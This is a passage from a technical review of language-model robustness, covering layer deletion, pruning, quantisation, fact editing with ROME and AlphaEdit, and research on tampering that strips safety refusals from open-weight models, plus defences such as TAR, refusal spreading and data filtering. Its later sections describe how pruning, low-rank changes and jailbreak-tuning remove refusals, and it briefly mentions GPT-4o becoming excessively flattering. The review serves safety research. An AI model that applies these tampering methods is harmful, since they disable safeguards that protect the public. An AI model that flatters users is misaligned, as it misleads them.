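Deleting a layer removes millions of weights at once, whereas flipping a bit changes only one. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Pythia models still kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy after a layer was deleted or two were swapped, leaving aside the sensitive layers at the ends. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of the middle layers matters less than their presence.

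These figures are per token. If a damaged model picks the original token 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it reproduces a 100-token passage exactly is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent. Many of the changed tokens may be just as good, but a 95 per cent retention rate does not mean that 95 per cent of long answers stay correct.

Redundancy is one reason that predictions survive. Another is self-repair, in which later layers change what they add after an earlier part is removed. Researchers also call this the Hydra effect. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score of the right token. Deleting that layer would lower the score by 2.0 if nothing else changed. If the later layers respond by adding 1.4 more than before, the score falls by only 0.6.

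Layer normalisation can produce some self-repair without a special backup system. Removing one term from the running sum often makes the sum smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges the terms that remain. Later layers may also contain parts that contribute more when a prediction is weak than when it is already strong.

Only layers after the damage can repair it, and two results fit this. Swapping the last two layers ruined the Pythia models' predictions, although GPT-2's stayed mostly intact. Huang and colleagues found that errors in activations did more harm in the last three or four layers than in earlier ones, though the difference was small, about one to two points in one model.

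Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was sturdier than Pythia partly because its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model so it can't rely too heavily on any of them. GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Both families are old, and the largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

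### Pruning and low-precision storage

Developers damage weights on purpose to make models smaller and faster, for example by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. The Amazon researchers cite a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, which found that 30 to 50 per cent of the weights can be removed without retraining, but that performance collapses quickly beyond that point. Lad and colleagues cite a finding that removing about 70 per cent of attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) or 20 per cent of MLP blocks has little effect on performance.

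These figures don't measure tolerance of random damage, because people who prune a model choose weights they expect to be harmless to remove. Simple pruning removes the smallest weights, which usually contribute least. In LLaMA-2, zeroing the least important 3 per cent left perplexity on Spanish text at 17.1, while zeroing a random 3 per cent raised it by 11 per cent. An attacker chooses weights whose alteration will do harm. Benchmarks of general ability can also miss narrow damage, such as the removal of safety-related neurons or an edit to a single fact.

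Low-precision storage changes nearly every weight a little. To store numbers in 8 bits, a program divides their range into equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. The step size depends on the largest and smallest values:

step = (max − min) / number of steps

Dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 127 steps makes each step about 0.016. If one value is 100, the steps grow to about 0.8, and nearly all the other values round to one of three numbers. The very large activation that a super weight creates can have this effect when a program rounds activations as well as weights. The table shows the perplexities that Yu and colleagues measured in 16 bits, in 8 bits, and in 8 bits with that activation held out and restored at full precision.

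| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits, large activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 |

Rounding all the weights and activations raised perplexity by only 2.6 per cent in Llama-7B. Perplexity rose more in OLMo-7B, but special treatment of one unusually large activation removed three quarters of the increase. Much of the damage in that model therefore came from this outlier rather than from the small rounding errors in billions of weights.

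### How one model can be both sturdy and fragile

Random and chosen damage to LLaMA-2 differ first in which weights they hit. Yu and colleagues list a single super weight, on which the model depends, for the smaller version. Random damage to 3 per cent of the weights misses it 97 per cent of the time. Pruning the smallest weights also spares it because it is fairly large, and rounding hardly changes it if the program handles outliers well. An experimenter can therefore alter many weights in any of these ways and leave the super weight almost unchanged.

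The size of the disturbance also matters. Small rounding errors have different signs, so they partly cancel in a sum of thousands of products. Deleting a layer removes only that layer's terms from the running sum that passes through the model. But if a flipped exponent bit puts a value of 10³⁰ into that running sum, normalisation shrinks everything else to almost nothing.

Removing a super weight takes away one small number, which shrinks the large activation it sustains. The model seems unable to compensate because all the later layers learned to work with that activation present, rather than using it as one of many signals for a particular token.

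If this account is right, deleting the early layer that contains a super weight should ruin a model, even though the model can lose most other layers one at a time. None of these studies tested that prediction. Lad and colleagues studied GPT-2, Pythia and early Phi models, while Yu and colleagues studied Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3, so no model appears in both sets of experiments. Deleting each layer of Llama-7B in turn would be a simple test.

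A ruined model may also have lost less than its perplexity suggests. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the most important 1 per cent of weights in the smaller LLaMA-2, which raised its English perplexity to more than 4 million. They then trained it on 2,000 samples of Chinese. When the zeroed weights were free to change, English perplexity fell to 14.4, close to the 14.0 of a model that had lost only its least important 1 per cent. When those weights were held at zero, English perplexity was still about 158,000 after the same training, and about 5,300 after 200,000 samples. Two thousand samples of Chinese can't have taught the model English again, so most of its English must have survived in the other 99 per cent of the weights, but the model could not use it without the missing 1 per cent.

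## Editing single facts in the weights

A developer may want to change one fact in a finished model, for example because a company has a new chief executive. Retraining the model would cost far too much. Model editing instead changes a small part of the weights so that the model gives the new answer, ideally with no other effect. The same technique can insert false information just as easily.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

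Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Space Needle") lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring the running sum at the subject's last token in a middle layer recovered 8.7 points. MLP blocks mattered more than attention at that token.

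ROME therefore treats one middle MLP block as a store of facts. The block computes a list of numbers for the subject, called the key, and multiplies it by a table of weights W. The block then adds the result, called the value, to the running sum. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor needs the subject's key k and a value v that leads the model to say "Paris".

The key varies with the text before the subject, so ROME averages it over 50 short random openings. To find v, a program tries out values in place of the block's normal output and adjusts them until "Paris" becomes likely. It also penalises values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The weights stay fixed until the last step, which replaces W with

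Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the old one. C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a table in which every row is a multiple of the same row, which is what "rank one" means. (A LoRA correction of rank 1 has the same form.)

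Multiplying Ŵ by k makes the fraction cancel and leaves exactly v, so the edited block returns the new value. For any other key x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times

(C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Without C, if k is (2, 1), the key (−1, 2) gives 0, so its value doesn't change. The key (1, 1) gives 3/5, so it receives 60 per cent of the change meant for the Space Needle. C⁻¹ reduces this interference by shifting the update towards directions that ordinary keys rarely use.

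### What counts as a successful edit

An edit should change the answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, and leave other facts alone. Meng and colleagues built a dataset to test this, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert. For each statement, they also tested neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks that really are in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the desired answer.

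| Model | Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbours intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Models learned the new fact through fine-tuning but also applied it to neighbouring subjects, which ROME mostly avoided. These scores only compare two probabilities. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer, "Paris", 2 per cent and the old one, "Seattle", 1 per cent, even if it would write neither. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

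ROME also doesn't derive the consequences of a new fact. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he had invented the first vaccine. An edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still list it as a Seattle landmark. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update those facts.

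### One edit that ruins the model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, tested ROME and three other editing methods on three models, making each edit on a fresh copy. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences exceeded 1,000. ROME caused collapses in all three models when used to insert statements from CounterFact.

| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Perplexity before | Highest perplexity after one edit |
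|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68.4 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50.3 | 184,391 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 37.3 | 7,751 |

The worst of these models scored little better than chance on multiple-choice tests. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 45–68 per cent to nearly zero.

Earlier tests could easily miss these failures, because 85 among 21,919 edits hardly change an average. Checking unrelated facts didn't reliably reveal them either. One edited GPT-2 XL got a perfect score on that check even though its perplexity was 6,275.

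In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the harmful edits usually had a single common word at the start of the prompt as their subject, as in an edit that changed the creator of Minecraft to IBM. In Llama-2-7B, the subjects were names ending with a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr."

### A mistake in the code

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described such edits as "a fundamental limitation of ROME". Two of its researchers soon revised this view in *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024), which traced the collapses to a mistake in ROME's published code. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mistake in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*.

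The formula uses the same key k throughout, but the code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the subject with no text before it in others. With a single key, the denominator (C⁻¹k)ᵀk behaves like a squared length and is always positive, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. The numerator was also about twice as large for the edits that caused collapse, so the update was roughly 500 times its usual size.

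The two keys are usually similar enough that the mistake does no harm. But the first token of a text produces unusual activations in these models, possibly because attention has no earlier tokens to draw on. Llama-2-7B and some newer models avoid this problem because their software puts a special marker before every text, but these models also collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the marker. The cases with full stops remain unexplained, though using one key prevented those collapses too.

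With the averaged key throughout, perplexity stayed near normal in all three models. But the new fact took hold in only 5 to 31 per cent of the difficult edits, because a prompt that starts with the subject still produces the unusual key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompt, that figure rose to between 91 and 100 per cent, but paraphrases succeeded in only 17 to 33 per cent of cases.

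### Many edits to the same model

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J. Afterwards, the model preferred the new fact in 62.4 per cent of cases with the original code and 97.9 per cent with the corrected code. The correction prevented the sudden collapse, but the model still declined gradually. With the corrected code, only 59.5 per cent of neighbouring facts were intact after the edits, compared with 80.6 per cent when each edit was made to a fresh model.

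The update formula above suggests why. Few keys give exactly zero in it, so an edit shifts most other values slightly. If each edit pushes an unrelated value by a similar amount in a random direction, 5,000 edits move it about 71 times (√5,000) as far as one edit does.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how general ability changes as edits accumulate in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-2-7B on MMLU. The unedited model scored 45.9%. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once, and PMET is a related method. MEND trains a separate network to predict suitable weight changes.

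| Method | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| MEND | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

Most methods were safe up to about 20 edits, but KN, which changes individual neurons, ruined the model within ten. As with the chosen bit flips, a score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models responded to every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect.

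These limits don't carry over from one model to another. PMET left Llama-2-7B almost unharmed after 1,000 edits, but Mistral-7B scored zero after 20. The limits also differ between studies of the same model. When Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits to Llama-2-7B, its perplexity hardly changed with ROME but rose to about 44,600 with MEND. Li and colleagues found the reverse for both methods at 100 edits. Different settings or software are a likelier explanation than Yang and colleagues' exclusion of statements known to cause collapse, since a random 100 statements would include one of these for Llama-2-7B only about 9 per cent of the time.

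An editing method can also look safe because it does very little. In Yang and colleagues' study, MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity low through 107 difficult edits, but only 23 worked. Li and colleagues focused on general ability rather than whether the edits succeeded, so their table doesn't show whether a method is careful or just ineffective.

### Edits that spare other knowledge

ROME tries to keep the effect on other keys small. *AlphaEdit* (2024) goes further and forbids any effect on a chosen set of them. Let K₀ be a table whose columns are the keys of knowledge to preserve. The method computes a projection P that removes every direction those keys use, so PK₀ = 0. If Δ is the proposed update, the editor adds ΔP instead of Δ, and the preserved values don't change:

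(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample. In practice the program also treats directions those keys hardly use as unused, so the protection is approximate.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments and got nearly the same editing scores. After 2,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 99.3 per cent of cases, and the edits held for 93.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. But the share of neighbouring facts left intact fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent, probably because a neighbour's key resembles the edited subject's key more than it resembles the preserved sample.

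They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new fact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |

A model whose preference was random would score near 50 per cent. All four models reached that level at 5,000 edits, but GPT-J's score then recovered almost completely over the next 5,000, which is hard to explain. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. The decline in general ability is easier to believe, at least for Llama-3-8B, whose MMLU score fell gradually from about 0.6 to about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 10,000 edits.

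AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but not on Gemma-2-2B, where the new fact was the more likely answer only 45 per cent of the time. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP block's output before adding it to the running sum, which may break the method's assumption that a change in the weights reaches that sum unchanged. The test looks faulty on Phi-3, where AlphaEdit also seemed to fail. Before any editing, the model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about equal probability where only one was right, although a model of the same family did well on school science questions in the Amazon replication.

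The most troubling result is that models with excellent editing scores wrote incoherent passages. The program that generated the text was partly at fault. Replacing it helped the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or the code were responsible. A realistic test would have an edited model write complete answers and check whether they state the new fact in readable prose.

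### Does the fault lie in editing itself?

ROME's sudden collapses came from its code, so they don't count against editing in general. But the gradual decline appeared with several methods and continued after ROME was corrected. A weight matrix with H columns can map at most H independent keys to freely chosen values. The knowledge to be preserved already takes up much of that capacity, so repeated edits to the same matrix must eventually disturb something already stored. Better methods can postpone that point from tens of edits to thousands.

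*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) raises a second general difficulty, that a model's own activations may make poor keys. In LLaMA-2-7B, different ways of referring to Slovenia produced noticeably different keys, so an edit tied to one may miss another. The paper proposes a separate pathway for keys that doesn't depend on these activations. This would still be editing, but it would involve more than changing existing weights.

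### Weakening a whole ability

Editors can also target an ability instead of a fact. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) trained rank-2 LoRA corrections that bring the probabilities of right and wrong answers on one task closer together. They penalised corrections that had a large effect on general text, to protect the model's other behaviour.

In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on the targeted task fell by 20 points for translation, 21 for common sense and 43 for identifying who receives something in a sentence. Perplexity stayed between 11.1 and 11.2, and the average score on 24 kinds of task fell from 0.50 to 0.47 at worst. When Fu and colleagues targeted common sense in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on it fell by 10 to 38 points.

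Fu and colleagues describe this as removing an ability, but "weakening" is more accurate. Each test set had only 20 to 40 questions, so a drop of 20 points means four to eight more wrong answers. They compared SCALPEL with eight methods that locate important components and then add noise to them. Those methods often did more damage elsewhere, but the comparison favours SCALPEL because its training penalised such damage and adding noise does not. They don't report whether a little further training would bring the ability back, as it brought back much of LLaMA-2's English.

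## Is safety behaviour easier to remove than ability?

The SCALPEL experiments weakened one skill at a time with a small correction to the weights. A safety-trained model's refusals seem at least as vulnerable to this kind of change. Some researchers think refusals depend on a small part of the model, which an attacker can remove without harming the rest. The tampered model then stops refusing harmful requests but keeps the ability to help with them.

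### Three per cent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Setting fewer than 3 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights to zero raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90 per cent. Its average accuracy on six tests of language and common sense stayed above 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent before.

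That loss of ability may be larger than it looks. Three of the tests offer two options and the other three mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5 per cent. A fall from 58 to just above 50 would remove almost two fifths of the model's margin above that score. After a low-rank change, similar in form to a LoRA correction, the model complied with 71 per cent of harmful requests and still scored 58 per cent on the tests.

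Wei and colleagues counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Their figures therefore show that the model stopped refusing, but not that its answers were useful.

Refusals and ability also depend on some of the same weights. When the researchers removed the weights that mattered most for refusals without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent, no better than guessing. Removing a random 10 per cent of the weights pushed accuracy below 50 per cent and weakened refusals too. Accidental damage therefore harms both, and removing refusals while keeping most of the ability requires choosing the weights carefully.

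In a test by Wei and colleagues, protecting this small set of weights did little to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. They froze the weights most important for refusals and fine-tuned the model on ordinary, harmless instructions. After 50 examples, the model complied with 91 per cent of harmful requests, whether they had frozen none of its weights or 48 per cent of them. With 67 per cent frozen, it still complied with 85 per cent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the small set of weights can explain why pruning removes refusals, but not why fine-tuning does.

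Later studies, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, review, found that still smaller changes to a model can be enough.

None of these experiments involved equal effort to remove a refusal and a skill from the same model. SCALPEL weakened selected skills with little effect on the model's other abilities, so some abilities can also be weakened separately.

### Why refusals might be shallow

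Developers add refusals after pretraining has given the model most of its knowledge, and they use far less data to do it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko rebuilt refusals in models they had deliberately weakened, using only 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers and 1,000 other examples. A behaviour that takes so little training to add may take equally little to remove.

Such brief training probably changes few of the model's computations. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A pretrained model can already recognise a request for help with fraud and write either a refusal or instructions, so safety training only has to make the refusal more likely.

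A refusal also depends heavily on the first few words of the reply. Wei and colleagues note that openings such as "Sure" or "I am sorry" strongly affect what follows. Suppose the probability that a model starts with "Sorry" is 0.9 and the probability that it starts with "Sure" is 0.1. Reducing the gap between the two tokens' scores (logits) by 2.2 makes them equally likely. By contrast, solving a long maths problem requires getting many tokens right, which no single shift would achieve.

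Redundancy may not protect refusals the way it protects next-token prediction. A model can lose a middle layer and still predict most tokens, perhaps because pretraining optimised every layer to contribute to prediction. Brief safety training may not have encouraged backup mechanisms for refusal.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models might have held up better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Of the nine kinds of tampering it used, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six on harmful data, and one alters the model's activations while it runs.

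The researchers scored harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and a specific and convincing answer gets close to 1. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, some tampered models looked dangerous but had lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for instance, fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

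Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Taking the best of 40 attempts inflates these scores a little, but an attacker can also make 40 attempts. The most damaging method was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with the kinds of prompts people use to get round refusals. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct were about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

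Post-training made little difference to the worst-case score. Qwen3-4B scored 0.85 with post-training and 0.89 without it. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions scored slightly higher, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing. If safety training had changed these models deeply, we would expect a bigger difference between the two versions.

Most of the defended models did no better. One of them used TAR, a method introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which describes it as the first to withstand the paper's tests. In TamperBench, TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but the model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 18 per cent is not far above guessing. About 8 of the 27 percentage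 points lost were due to answers in the wrong format, and the rest to wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, and harmful fine-tuning still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70.

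### Thousands of steps or several hundred

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often claim their defences can resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers tested these defences, even the best held out for only several hundred training steps.

Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. Casper and colleagues give the claims in examples and the outside results in steps, but Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with both figures in steps. With 16 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, which is not far from several hundred.

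The choice of attack matters more. Developers often train a defence against a narrow class of attacks and test it on similar ones, while an outside tester can change the learning rate, the data or the method. TamperBench tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every version of the defences tuned this way scored at least 0.82.

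### Spreading refusals through the network

If refusals are fragile because they depend on a few units, training a model to spread them across more units might make them less fragile. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They identified the units most involved in refusals and gradually switched them off while training the model to keep refusing, so that other parts had to take over. At the end they switched the original units back on.

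The table shows harm scores on StrongREJECT before and after this treatment. The first pruning attack finds its targets by the same method as the defence, and the second uses a different method.

| Model | First pruning attack | Second pruning attack | Attack on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
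| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Pruning three times as many units raised the scores for the first attack only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The models lost little ability from the treatment, with most scores on general tests changing by less than 4 points. They also didn't start refusing many harmless requests that sound dangerous, although the training data included examples from the test set used to measure this.

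Some of the improvement came from the extra safety training alone. In Gemma, the same training without switching anything off lowered the score for the first attack from 0.71 to 0.52, which is two fifths of the full method's drop to 0.23. Switching off random units gave 0.50, and switching off all the refusal units at the start gave 0.38, so choosing the right units and switching them off gradually both seem to help. Training for longer gave a worse score of 0.32, so the method may be sensitive to its settings.

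It is less certain that refusals became more spread out. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure this directly, because current methods for finding the relevant units are imperfect. The treated models also resisted manipulative prompts better. In Gemma, the average success rate of ten kinds of prompt fell from 42 to 13 per cent. This could mean that refusals became stronger in general, whether or not they became more spread out.

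The researchers excluded harmful fine-tuning, the most damaging attack in TamperBench, from their tests. A wider mechanism might be just as easy to bypass, since fine-tuning removed refusals in Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment even though the original mechanism was left in place. Resistance to one attack also does not reliably predict resistance to another. With an earlier defence, Circuit Breaker, Llama-3-8B had a harm score of 0.16 under the first pruning attack but 0.79 under the second.

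### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build safety in earlier, by keeping models from learning dangerous facts. They removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous biology, to measure what the models knew. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on that test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

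The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this resistance was more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after pretraining.

The researchers also used circuit breaking, the method behind Circuit Breaker, to suppress the same knowledge in a model that had already learned it. The suppression quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Knowledge that developers suppress after a model has learned it can thus return as easily as compliance does. How hard a safeguard is to remove may depend more on when developers introduce it than on whether it concerns behaviour or knowledge.

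*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. The researchers changed the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned the models for 293 steps. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

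| Model | Training items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, equivalent form | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower equivalent form | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training items, the filtered model's disadvantage disappeared. On the held-out items, which are the better test of knowledge, it shrank from about 15 points to 6. With three runs and standard deviations of up to 5 points, the remaining 6-point gap could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering gave no protection. The last row weakens the original interpretation more, because an unfiltered model can look as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues limit the conclusion to these runs, which were far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. A longer test with the equivalent forms would show whether the advantage lasts.

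Filtering also did not stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which a search tool might supply. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to comply needs no precise knowledge. If so, the method in *Deep Ignorance* can limit what a model is able to do after it stops refusing, but can't make its refusals last.

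The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors, so they are not a large obstacle in themselves. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

### Open weights and online services

Most of these attacks require a copy of the weights, so customers of an online service can't prune the model or change its activations. The company can also run separate programs that screen requests and replies, monitor for misuse and close accounts, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

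Some services let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The service can inspect that data, but Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that disguise harmful training examples well enough to pass inspection. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals without anyone intending it. The service can still test the fine-tuned model before making it available, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

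Developers can also correct mistakes more easily in a model they offer as a service. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, because no developer can recall the copies people already have.

A model trained on filtered data can still use sensitive information supplied in its prompt, and this weakness could be useful in a service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give such a model access to a database of sensitive biology only when it works for trusted users. A company can't enforce this restriction on a model with open weights, because users decide what to put in the prompt.

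Developers therefore need to find out what tampering can do to an open model before they release it. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release.
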